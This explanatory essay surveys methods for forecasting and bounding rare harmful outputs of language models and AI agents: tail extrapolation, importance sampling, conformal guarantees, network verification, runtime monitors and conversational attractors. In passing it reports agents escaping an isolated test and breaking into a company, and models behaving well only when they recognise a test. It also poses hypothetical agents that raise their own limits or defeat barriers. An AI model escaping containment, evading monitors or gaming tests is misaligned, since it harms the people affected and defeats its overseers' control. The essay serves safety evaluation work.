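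The elicitation probability of a query is the chance that one sampled response to it shows a given behaviour. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this probability to forecast failures in deployments much larger than the test. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

They consider n queries with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ. The worst-query risk is the largest of these probabilities, which indicates how dangerous the most dangerous query will be. The aggregate risk is the chance that at least one of the n responses shows the behaviour:

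aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Multiplying together each response's chance of being harmless gives the chance that every response is harmless. The total risk can be high even when the risk from each query is low. If 100,000 customers each send a message with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a fraudulent payment, the chance of at least one such payment is 63%.

A third measure, the behaviour frequency, is the share of queries that routinely produce the behaviour, meaning that their elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%.

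### Extending a straight line

The highest elicitation probability among 100,000 queries will usually exceed the highest among 1,000, because there are more chances to hit on a bad one. Jones and colleagues found that the increase often follows a regular pattern, which shows up if each probability p is replaced by a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p. It spreads out the tiny probabilities, and any value it takes corresponds to a probability between 0 and 1.

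Let S(ψ) be the fraction of queries that score above ψ. The method assumes that among the highest scores the logarithm of this fraction lies on a straight line:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative, since fewer queries reach higher scores. Now let Q be the score that one query in n exceeds, so that S(Q) = 1/n. Substituting this gives

ln(1/n) = aQ + b

−ln n = aQ + b

Q = −(ln n + b)/a

The formula printed by Jones and colleagues has a minus sign before b, which appears to be a mistake. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives a plus sign.

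Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability p of 1 in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10,000. Then −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If −ln p follows a straight line against the number of queries when both axes are logarithmic, each further tenfold increase in queries cuts −ln p by a third of its current value.

| Queries | −ln p for the worst query | Its elicitation probability |
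|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 2.7 | 6.5% |

With the misprinted sign, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 99.6% instead of 1.7%.

Small errors in the measured points also grow as the line is extended. If the value measured for the worst query in 1,000 had been about 3 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 0.3%. The researchers reduced this problem by fitting the line to the ten highest scores in the test, but ten is still a small number of points.

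The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which climatologists also use to fit upper limits to heat records. For a wide class of distributions, the distribution of a large sample's maximum approaches one of three shapes. One of them, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail that is straight on this kind of plot. The theory doesn't show that a language model's scores belong to the Gumbel class. To support that assumption, Jones and colleagues rely on their data and on an analogy with the regular way models' errors fall during training.

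### How the forecasts did

For the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers measured how likely each query was to elicit one particular sentence of instructions from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both from before safety training. They then used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how likely the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 would be to elicit that sentence.

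The comparison method, called the log-normal baseline, fitted a bell curve to all the scores in the test, not only the highest ones.

| Worst-query forecasts | Straight line | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The straight line came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but its average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. An assessor who gets one forecast for one dangerous behaviour can't tell whether it is one of these large misses.

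Overestimates are safer than underestimates, and the straight line did much better than the baseline in this respect. Schwarzer and Niekum later showed that the usual way of plotting the test scores tends to make the line too steep, which may explain why most of the forecasts were too high.

The line's advantage was larger for behaviour frequency. Its average error was a factor of about 6, while the baseline was typically off by a factor of several thousand. For aggregate risk, the average error was a factor of about 20 for the line and about 300 for the baseline.

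One particular sentence is a poor proxy for harmful help in general, because a model can word the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers therefore sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained a key term. They also tested a form of persistence baseline, which assumes that the worst query in use will be no worse than the worst in the test. The line was off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, and persistence by about 3. When the worst query stayed below 50% in the test but exceeded 50% in the larger set, the line correctly predicted this 75% of the time. This is better evidence for premise 2 than OpenAI's replay study, in which the forecasts didn't beat persistence overall.

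Jones and colleagues also varied the instructions describing what kind of assistant Claude 3.5 Sonnet should be, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The line again did better on single questions, but the two methods did about equally well on averages over sets of ten questions. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may also be weak evidence of what it would do as an agent.

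All these models date from 2024. The deployments in the experiments were also at most 1,000 times the size of the test, because the researchers had to generate every query to check the forecasts. A popular model receives billions of queries a day, so a forecast from 1,000 test queries would have to extend the line several powers of ten beyond the range they checked.

### When the line bends

The method assumes that the test queries come from the same source as the real ones. Even when they do, it can fail if the source contains a rare and dangerous kind of query. Suppose that 1 complaint in 10,000 uses a trick that gives the sender a 50% chance of a fraudulent refund. A test of 1,000 complaints has a 90% chance of including none of these. The shop would then fit its line to ordinary complaints, and might forecast that the worst of 100,000 complaints has a 1.7% chance of a fraudulent refund.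 About ten of those 100,000 would use the trick, so the true worst case would be 50%.

Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this on toxic user prompts from WildChat. Their risk score was the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven open models they tested, which came from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. In the example they plot, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

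The tail can also change shape even when no new kind of query appears. If the highest scores rise faster than the fitted line, the forecast will be too low, and if they level off, it will be too high. Such a bend is seldom visible in ten points from a small test, because it may start beyond them.

Schwarzer and Niekum reduce the forecast's error by changing the model. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test and a large mock deployment, measured how far the line missed the highest scores in the deployment, and adjusted the model to reduce the miss. They tried this on a small model instructed never to reveal a password. The training cut the forecast's squared error about sixtyfold on new passwords and also made the model far less likely to leak them.

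Making a model easier to forecast doesn't automatically make it safer. In a run without the added safeguards, the forecasts improved, but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. The experiments used only models with up to 8 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading ones.

The estimates also become less accurate when deployment differs from testing. When the researchers fitted the line only to the mildest family of attacks on the password and checked it against the others, the squared error more than quadrupled. Jones and colleagues did not study such differences, and they acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model.

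Adaptation undermines the arithmetic as well as the fit. The 1.7% query in the worked example matters little if only one customer in 100,000 sends it. If that customer posts it on a forum and 100 people copy it, the query is no longer rare, and the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 81%, even though the elicitation probability is still 1.7%.

### Making rare outputs common

Testers often search for prompts that make a model fail. As *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes, finding such a prompt doesn't show how often the failure occurs. Importance sampling, an old statistical technique, estimates how often failures occur by making them more common and then correcting for the change.

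Angell and colleagues apply it to the responses to a single query. They alter a copy of the model's internal signals so that it gives harmful answers more readily, sample from the copy, and weight each harmful answer by

(probability under the original model) / (probability under the altered copy)

Suppose the original gives one particular harmful answer 1 time in 10,000 and the copy gives it half the time. Each occurrence from the copy then counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. In 500 samples the tester sees about 250 occurrences, which add up to 0.05 failures, a rate of 1 in 10,000. Sampling the original 500 times would most likely not have produced the answer at all.

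In tests, the estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The chance of a harmful answer also depended heavily on how the query was worded. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the model Phi-4 had about a 1 in a million chance of giving a harmful answer, but one innocent-looking rewording raised it to 19%. A precise estimate for one wording may therefore be a poor guide to what happens when a customer words the same request differently.

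Angell and colleagues could still predict the worst case among queries they had held back, but their test was easy. They split 7,725 rewordings of 309 questions at random, so nearly every question must have had versions both in the held-back set and in the set used for prediction. The held-back set was therefore very unlikely to contain a new kind of question, which is the main danger for the straight-line forecast.

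The same technique works on inputs. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) concentrates its tests on the kinds of question that a model tends to get wrong, then reweights the results. It found that, among models with more than 99.9% accuracy, some failed up to 2.4 times as often as others, though an ordinary benchmark would show them all as nearly perfect.

Altering a model requires access to its weights, which outside assessors of commercial models usually lack. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses only prompts and responses, and estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. To estimate how often a model writes an absurdly long reply, a tester could start with 200 prompts and keep the 20 that produce the longest replies. The tester then generates variations of those prompts that produce replies at least as long,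 and again keeps the top 10%. After four stages, the remaining prompts represent a 1 in 10,000 event, because 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001.

Eshra and colleagues applied this method to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which are much newer than the models in the straight-line experiments, but they measured only overlong replies for these two. A mathematical rule also selects the tokens in their prompts, and few customers would write similar prompts. Eshra and colleagues say the probabilities are for comparing models under controlled conditions and do not estimate how often the behaviour will occur in use.

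### Estimating from a model's internals

Every method described so far, except straight-line extrapolation, has to find some examples of the failure. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, looked for a method that needs none. They fed random strings of tokens to three very small models and tried to estimate how often a particular token would be the model's top choice. They measured the true probabilities, which lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, by running each model about 4 billion times. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs.

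The paper's best method of this kind records the list of numbers inside the model just before it chooses a token. It splits each list into two parts that are uncorrelated across the runs and treats them as independent, so the first part from any run can be combined with the second part from any other. 65,000 runs yield about 4 billion artificial combinations, and the method estimates the token's probability as the share of them that would produce it. A token that never appeared in the real runs may well appear among the combinations.

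Uncorrelated parts can still be dependent, and a dependence that matters only in rare cases would make the estimate wrong without showing up in the sample. In the experiments, this method did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling.

Wu and Hilton remain interested in internal methods because searching for examples can be hopeless. They illustrate this with a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code that nobody can reverse. No search will find an input that produces a chosen code, but treating the codes as random makes that code's probability easy to calculate. A later study of the same problem, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), reports that importance sampling often finds no input that triggers the rarest tokens, so its estimate falls to zero.

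Such methods might one day help with models that behave well only when they recognise a test. The tester would define a range of inputs wide enough to include real use and estimate the chance of a disaster anywhere within it, without finding the input that would cause it. Existing results are far from making this possible. They concern a single token from models of up to four layers, whereas a harmful act by an agent usually takes a long series of tokens and tool calls.

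### Conformal guarantees

Conformal prediction assumes nothing about the shape of the tail. Suppose the shop has records of 999 refunds and wants a limit that the next one probably won't exceed. It takes the tenth largest, say £140. The next refund then has at most a 1% chance of exceeding £140.

The proof assumes only that the 999 old refunds and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. The new refund is then equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000. It can exceed the tenth-largest old refund only if it is among the top ten, which has a 10 in 1,000 chance. In general, the chance of exceeding the k-th largest of n past values is at most k/(n + 1). The values can be anything a tester can rank, such as a grader's ratings of how harmful each reply is.

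Conformal prediction's guarantee holds however the model works internally, but the number of past cases limits how small a probability it can guarantee. The highest limit it can set is the largest past refund, and the next refund has up to a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding that. A shop that wants a 1 in a million guarantee needs 999,999 past cases, so for rare outputs the method is about as demanding as the rule of three.

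The 1% is also an average over all customers and over which refunds happened to be in the records. The rate could be 0.5% for most customers and 20% for the few who write in Welsh. Exchangeability fails if the shop raises its prices, updates the agent or enters the Christmas season, or if customers learn which messages bring larger refunds, because new refunds then tend to differ from the old ones. The straight line would fail in those cases too, but it can estimate the rates of events rarer than 1 in 1,000, which the conformal guarantee can't do from 999 refunds.

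## Bounds on everything a system can output

The £140 limit from conformal prediction leaves a 1% chance that the next refund will be larger. Some decisions need a limit that always holds. Whether an AI system can have one depends on what its output range means, because people use the phrase for three different things:

- the outputs that are possible at all
- the outputs that have more than a negligible probability
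- the effects that the outputs can have in the world

### Almost any text is possible

For a language model, the possible outputs include nearly every text. Each token's probability comes from a score z that the model gives it:

P(token i) = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + e^(z₃) + …)

The exponential of a number is never zero, so every token has some chance of coming next, and every string of tokens has some chance of appearing. (Computers round the very smallest probabilities to zero, but this excludes little that anyone cares about.)

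Knowing that an output is possible therefore tells us almost nothing about how likely it is. Suppose a harmful reply requires one particular string of 100 tokens, each with a one in a million chance given the tokens before it. The whole string then has a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰⁰, and a model that wrote a trillion replies a second for the age of the universe would almost certainly never produce it. But if a customer pasted the same string into a message and asked the agent to repeat it, each token might have a 99% chance, and the whole string would probably appear within a few attempts.

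Many operators use truncated sampling, which sets the probability of unlikely tokens to exactly zero. One version keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold such as 95%. If the top three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 6%, the software keeps those three, discards the rest and rescales the three probabilities to total 100%. This makes many replies to a given prompt impossible. But the software selects tokens by probability without regard to harm, so a harmful token with a 6% chance is kept, and rescaling raises its chance to 6.25%. The excluded tokens also differ from prompt to prompt, so truncation rules out very little across all prompts.

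A fixed output format narrows the range much more. The software can block every token that would break the format. If the refund agent must choose between asking for a photograph, passing the customer to a human, refusing, and refunding a whole number of pounds from 0 to 200, it has exactly 204 possible outputs, whatever the customer writes, though it can still choose the wrong one. If the format also includes a field for a message to the customer, that field can contain nearly any text.

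### Outputs with more than a negligible probability

The second kind of range leaves out the 10⁻⁶⁰⁰ cases, but it is incomplete until someone states which prompts it covers. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf and colleagues (2023) proved within a simplified mathematical framework that if training leaves a behaviour any probability, some prompts can trigger it, and the chance of this rises with the prompt's length. So a probability that is negligible for ordinary customers may not be negligible for someone who searches for such prompts.

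Estimating a small probability is also different from bounding it. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) criticises existing work on rare behaviours for giving estimates with no guarantee of accuracy, and aims to supply bounds that have one. But to be certain about every input, an assessor has to analyse the network itself instead of sampling from it.

### Calculating a network's range

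Bounding every output is easiest for networks with only a few numbers as input and output, such as those that steer a vehicle. *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) defines the task as finding an interval that contains the network's output for every permitted input. The interval must also be tight, meaning that each end is within a chosen tolerance of an output that some permitted input produces.

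Here is a network small enough to analyse by hand:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. At least one of the two terms is therefore 0, and y is the distance between x₁ and x₂. If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, so does y.

Interval arithmetic looks for this range by following the lowest and highest value of each quantity through the network:

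1. x₁ − x₂ lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1.
2. ReLU(x₁ − x₂) therefore lies between 0 and 1.
3. By the same reasoning, ReLU(x₂ − x₁) lies between 0 and 1.
4. Their sum y lies between 0 and 2.

The interval is correct, since it contains every value y can take, but it is twice as wide as necessary. For y to reach 2, x₁ would have to be both greater and less than x₂, which is impossible. The upper bound is too high because the method treats the two terms as if they could vary independently.

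Researchers call this the dependency problem. *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* (2022) illustrates it by subtracting an interval from itself. If x lies between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives −1 to 1. The excess grows when one layer's intervals feed into the next. If every layer doubled the width, as in the small network, the range would be about 1,000 times too wide after ten layers.

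*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) describes two remedies. The first carries formulas such as x₁ − x₂ through the network instead of numbers, which preserves some of the connections between values. The second splits the inputs into smaller ranges. Cutting both ranges at ½ gives four cases for the small network. If x₁ is in the upper half and x₂ in the lower, the second term is always 0 and y is at most 1. The same bound holds with the inputs swapped. If both inputs are in the same half, they differ by at most ½, so each term is at most ½ and the sum is at most 1. Together, the four cases give the exact range, 0 to 1.

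Splitting soon produces too many cases to check. Halving the range of each of five inputs gives 32 cases, and doing the same for 100 inputs gives about 10³⁰, so verification programs split only where their bounds are too loose. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that the general problem is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that is fast for every network. Programs that handle large networks therefore usually return "don't know" in some cases, the same compromise that makes a checker workable despite Rice's theorem.

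### What verifiers have proved

The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network takes five numbers describing the situation and scores five possible pieces of advice. Researchers check whether the networks follow rules such as never reporting "no conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports how 13 programs did on 186 such checks. Three programs settled all of them within a limit of about two minutes per check. They proved that 139 of the rules hold for every input in the stated range, and found inputs that break the other 47. When researchers first ran these checks, some took days and some never finished.

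The competition also included larger networks and one closer to language:

| Network | Weights | Claim to check | Result for the winning program |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | about 13,000 each | A rule about the advice holds throughout a range of situations | 139 proved, 47 refuted |
| Sentence classifiers | about 4,000 each | The label stays the same throughout a region around a sentence's rewordings | 418 proved, 662 refuted |
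| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label survives tiny changes to every pixel | 123 of 200 proved |
| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label survives limited changes to the pixels | 18 of 18 proved |

VGGNet-16 is about 10,000 times the size of an ACAS Xu network, but the claims about it are much narrower. A proof for one photograph of a dog covers only slightly altered versions of that photograph, not other photographs of dogs. ACAS Xu has only five inputs, so a proof can cover a whole region of possible encounters.

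The proofs for the sentence classifiers have another gap, because they cover lists of numbers rather than sentences. These classifiers label messages to a chatbot, for example by whether the user is asking if it is human. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the proof covers a box in that 30-dimensional space. The box contains the rewordings that the researchers generated, but a user's new rewording may fall outside it. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers. Such a classifier could still be useful as a filter in front of a larger system, as its designers suggest.

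The verification programs can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. On the vision transformers, a program called ACT reported proofs for all 200 claims, far more than the winner's 123. ACT may have been correct, but we can't tell from this test, because its designers had already removed most of the images for which they could find counterexamples. A program that wrongly approved everything would therefore have lost few points.

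Rounding is another source of error. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but real chips round, as the 80 different answers about Feynman showed. An output very close to a limit can therefore be within the limit in the proof but cross it in the running system. Ladner and colleagues tightened their rules for counterexamples in 2026 because of this problem, but they acknowledge that borderline cases remain.

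### From small networks to language models

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to parts of language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives bounds for the first two layers of GPT-2, an old model with 124 million weights. The bounds concern attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. They hold only near particular inputs and don't limit what GPT-2 can write.

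Text is also harder to divide into ranges than the position of an aircraft. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of token sequences grows exponentially with their length. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens, and a customer's complaint is usually longer than that. A verifier that can only run the model and check its answers may have to try every sequence. To avoid this, a verifier needs a set of inputs with a simple description and a way to analyze many of them at once.

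Even a perfect verifier would need a precise claim to check, such as "this advice scores lower than that advice." Nobody knows how to state "the reply doesn't mislead the customer" that precisely, as a condition on token scores.

### Limiting effects

The third kind of range avoids most of these difficulties. An agent affects the world only through the connections that people give it or that it obtains, and an operator can limit each connection. The shop limits refunds to £200. A file system can let the agent read customer records but not change them, and a robot's motors can be too weak to break a bone. An operator can set these limits without knowing anything about the model's weights.

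The limit has to cover the quantity the shop wants to bound. A £200 limit on each refund still allows the agent to pay out £200,000 in 1,000 refunds. If the shop also limits the agent to 50 refunds a day, it can lose at most £10,000 a day through refunds.

The barrier also has to work. If the payment software checks that the number is within 200 but ignores the currency, it will allow a refund of 200 Kuwaiti dinars, which is worth several hundred pounds. If the agent can edit the software's settings, it can raise the limit. A barrier may also have a flaw that nobody knows about until an agent uses it, as when OpenAI's agents got out of a supposedly isolated test in July 2026 and broke into the company Hugging Face.

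A second barrier can help. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard calculation. If two barriers each fail once in 1,000 cases, and their failures are independent, they fail together once in a million. But two checks on the same server may fail in the same power cut, and an agent looking for a way through may defeat both with the same trick. The true rate of joint failure could then be close to 1 in 1,000.

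The hardest part is listing the effects, because a bound covers only the listed effects and gives no protection against those that nobody thought of. The shop's limits cover money that leaves through the payment system. They don't cover an email in which the agent promises a customer a new kitchen, or a misleading summary that persuades a manager to approve a £5,000 payment. If the agent tells the customer that the cracked kettle is safe to use, someone may get burned even though no money leaves the shop. A robot too weak to break a bone can still knock a pan of boiling water off a stove.

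Some limits depend on the situation, so they can't be a single fixed number. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a design in which a capable but unverified controller runs a system while a simpler one stands by. A monitor checks only whether the simpler controller could still return the system to safety.

A self-driving car moving at 20 metres per second towards a wall needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop if its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second. If the monitor checks ten times a second, and the car can accelerate by at most 3 metres per second every second, the worst the AI can do before the next check is accelerate for a tenth of a second. The car would then travel about 43 metres in total before stopping, so the monitor should brake once the wall is about that far away. This keeps the car from hitting the wall, even if nobody can predict how the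 AI will drive.

However, the guarantee assumes a dry road. On ice, the brakes might slow the car by only 1 metre per second every second. Stopping would then take 200 metres, and the car would hit the wall even though the monitor had worked as designed.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend guarantees of this kind to much more powerful systems. Their proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it won't. They also accept a weaker guarantee, an estimate of that limit that becomes more reliable with more computing time.

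The world model is needed because people care about outcomes. Without one, the shop could prove that its agent never writes the word "bleach", but not that the agent's advice never poisons anyone.

Dalrymple and his co-authors argue that testing alone can't justify high confidence in dangerous systems. OpenAI and others tested ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, whereas better engineering theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. The bridge example supports the case for theory more clearly than the case for proof, because engineers still rely on estimates and safety margins.

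Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, argues against the proposal in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says that even a model with a few billion weights, which he considers very small, is far too large for verification tools to analyse usefully. Defenders can reply that a verifier doesn't always need to analyse the model, because it can check each proposed action instead, as the braking monitor does.

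His other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a proof based on a world model still leaves someone to show that the model matches the world. He discusses a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that machines for making DNA should have to prove that each product is safe for humans. Biologists don't know what much of our genetic material does, so they couldn't write the world model that such a proof would need. Another critic, quoted in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, makes the same point about the Perseverance mission to Mars. Its engineers obtained a guarantee that the lander's software was free of certain errors, but not that the lander would land safely.

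The defenders answer that a world model can be imprecise as long as it errs on the safe side. It doesn't have to predict a temperature of 43°C if it correctly bounds the temperature below 50°C. In the braking example, the designers could assume that the brakes may be as weak as they are on ice. The guarantee would then hold on any road where the brakes work at least that well, but the car would have to start braking about 200 metres from every obstacle, even on a dry road.

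This reply works for cars, because engineers know roughly how bad a road can get, and a car that brakes early is still useful. It works much less well for DNA. A model that accounted for everything biologists don't know would classify nearly every new sequence as possibly harmful, so the verifier would approve almost nothing. The critics are right about cases like DNA, which are among those that worry people most.

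Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that sufficiently accurate world models must be possible, because an AI that can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity must be able to predict the world well. But the AI's knowledge may be stored in its weights in a form nobody can check. A verifier also has to cover every harmful plan, while an attacker needs to predict only that one plan will work.

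The defenders also propose monitors that compare the world model with what happens and switch to a safer controller when the two diverge. This works only if the divergence shows before the damage is done and there is a safe state to return to, as when a car can stop at the side of the road. No such state exists after the release of a virus, because nobody can recall it.

They expect AI to make the mathematical work much faster, and there is already some evidence. The AI model Claude Opus 4.8 did most of the work on Vibecheck, the program that came second in the 2026 verification competition, while Vibecheck's developers directed it over two months. Vibecheck scored 2,279 points in the main track, against the winner's 2,344, and gave no answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. But it checks claims about networks that people have already written down precisely, so its success is weaker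 evidence that AI will help people write correct models of biology or human behaviour.

A guarantee can allow for errors in the world model, but only if someone can estimate how common they are. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a proven guarantee over n steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

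With ε at 1 in 1,000, the formula guarantees a probability of only 37% over 1,000 steps. Raising this to 99% requires an ε of about 1 in 100,000. If developers estimate ε by testing, the rule of three applies again, and they would need about 300,000 independent steps under deployment conditions without an error in the world model.

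## Long runs and changed conditions

Under the formula (1 − ε)ⁿ, every error is permanent, so the guarantee weakens with each step. The climate, by contrast, can recover from warming because a warmer Earth radiates more heat into space, which cools it again. For an AI system's long-run behaviour to stay within a range, as premise 3 claims it does, something has to bring the system back after an error.

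### Leaving and returning

Suppose that at each step, an agent that is behaving acceptably goes wrong with probability a, and an agent that has gone wrong recovers with probability b. If p is the chance that the agent is outside the acceptable range now, its chance of being outside at the next step is

p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

In the long run this chance stops changing. Setting the expression equal to p gives

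p = a / (a + b)

If the agent has a 0.001 chance of leaving at each step (a) and, once outside, a 0.05 chance of returning (b), it spends 0.001/0.051 of its time outside, or about 2%. It leaves roughly once every 1,000 steps and stays out for 20 steps on average. We can't predict when it will leave, but its share of time outside stays near 2% as the run gets longer.

If the agent never recovers, b is 0 and the long-run answer changes completely.

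| Steps taken | Chance of being outside if b is 0.05 | Chance of being outside if b is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 2.0% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 2.0% | 63% |
| 5,000 | 2.0% | 99.3% |

After ten steps the two agents look almost the same, and a tester would need thousands of ten-step trials to tell them apart. Longer trials help only if the tester lets them continue after a failure. Stopping each trial at its first failure gives a good estimate of a but no information about b, and the long-run figure depends on both. Halving b from 0.05 to 0.025 nearly doubles the time the agent spends outside.

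An AI agent may come back into range because the model corrects its own mistake or a customer complains. A reset is the most dependable way to bring it back, because a new conversation starts with a clean text however badly the last one went. If the shop's refund agent never recovers by itself but every conversation ends after 50 steps, it spends about 2.5% of its time out of range, almost as little as the agent that recovers. However, a reset restores only the text. It doesn't recover money the agent has already paid out, and if the agent can save notes and read them in its next conversation, it may carry the problem over.

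### Acts that cannot be undone

Suppose that at each step outside the range, the agent has a 5% chance of recovering and a 1% chance of deleting the shop's only copy of its customer records. One in six lapses then ends in deletion. The agent lapses about once every 1,000 steps, so the records last about 6,000 steps on average. An agent that takes 10,000 steps a month has about an 80% chance of deleting them in the first month.

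Until then, its log would show acceptable behaviour more than 98% of the time. That average would be accurate but of little use to the shop, which needs to know the chance that the deletion ever happens. Climatologists can rely on long-run averages because the atmosphere behaves much the same after a heatwave as before, whereas the shop can't carry on as before without its records.

The shop can protect itself from the deletion without making the agent more predictable. If it makes daily backups, the deletion destroys only a day's work and the average becomes informative again. Or it can deny the agent permission to delete. Neither remedy works for an act that the shop can't reverse or block, such as disclosing a private address in an email that the agent is allowed to send.

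### Where long conversations end up

A tendency to move towards some state is useful only if that state is acceptable. Some AI conversations tend strongly towards a state that nobody chose.

Anthropic described the best-known case in May 2025 in the system card for Claude Opus 4, its report on its tests of the model. The researchers connected two copies of the model and told them little more than that they were free to do as they liked. In 90–100% of the conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and their own existence. They went on to thank each other profusely, and by turn 30 most conversations had turned to themes of cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or blank space in place of ordinary sentences. The word "consciousness" appeared in every one of 200 conversations, about 96 times on average. One conversation contained 2,725 spiral emojis.

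Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had neither expected the behavior nor intentionally trained for it. Apparently nobody forecast it before the experiment, but after reading a few dozen of these conversations, anyone could have forecast how the next one would end, though not its wording. The long-run behavior was therefore predictable only from observation, and only under the conditions the researchers had observed.

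Small changes in those conditions affected the outcome. When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns and usually didn't reach the spiritual stage. In automated safety tests, where the model had a task or a role, about 13% of conversations reached it within 50 turns. One of these began with a plan for a criminal network and ended in Buddhist phrases. That drift may be welcome in a safety test, but it would be a failure in an agent meant to handle refunds.

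The topic that conversations end on also differs between models. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of later experiments with the same design, reports that consciousness was the most common topic for Claude Sonnet 4, in about 72% of conversations. For Claude Opus 4.6 it was performativity, in about 46%, and for Claude Haiku 4.5 it was the conversation itself, in about 50%. Using one model's most common topic to predict a later model's would therefore have given the wrong answer.

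Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, looked for attractors in a more structured setting. They had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, one arguing in favour and the other against. Some debates paired two copies of the same model, and others paired different models. The researchers turned each reply into a list of 384 numbers representing its content and style, then subtracted the average for the topic to compare where debates on different topics ended.

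Debates between copies started out alike, but each model's replies moved towards a region characteristic of that model. The same regions reappeared when the researchers repeated some debates with different random draws, and a similar pattern appeared when they assigned no sides. To measure how separate the regions were, they divided the average squared distance between a model's final replies and those of the nearest other model by the spread of the first model's final replies. They treated scores above 1 as a sign of separation, and the models scored between 1.5 and 4.1. But this score can't fall below 1, and two models with identical regions would score 2. So the 4.1 for Gemini Flash is good evidence of a separate region, but the 1.5 for Nemotron alone is not.

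When different models debated, their final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than when each had debated itself. The figure was 68% for GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 nano, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended up slightly further apart. The influence was often mainly one-way. For example, models that debated Claude Haiku began to comment on the conversation itself, as Haiku does, while Haiku changed relatively little. Most of the change in a model's final replies was neither towards nor away from its partner's usual replies, though some of this may be ordinary variation between runs. A forecaster who knew where each model ends up when debating itself could therefore predict only roughly where the pair would end up.

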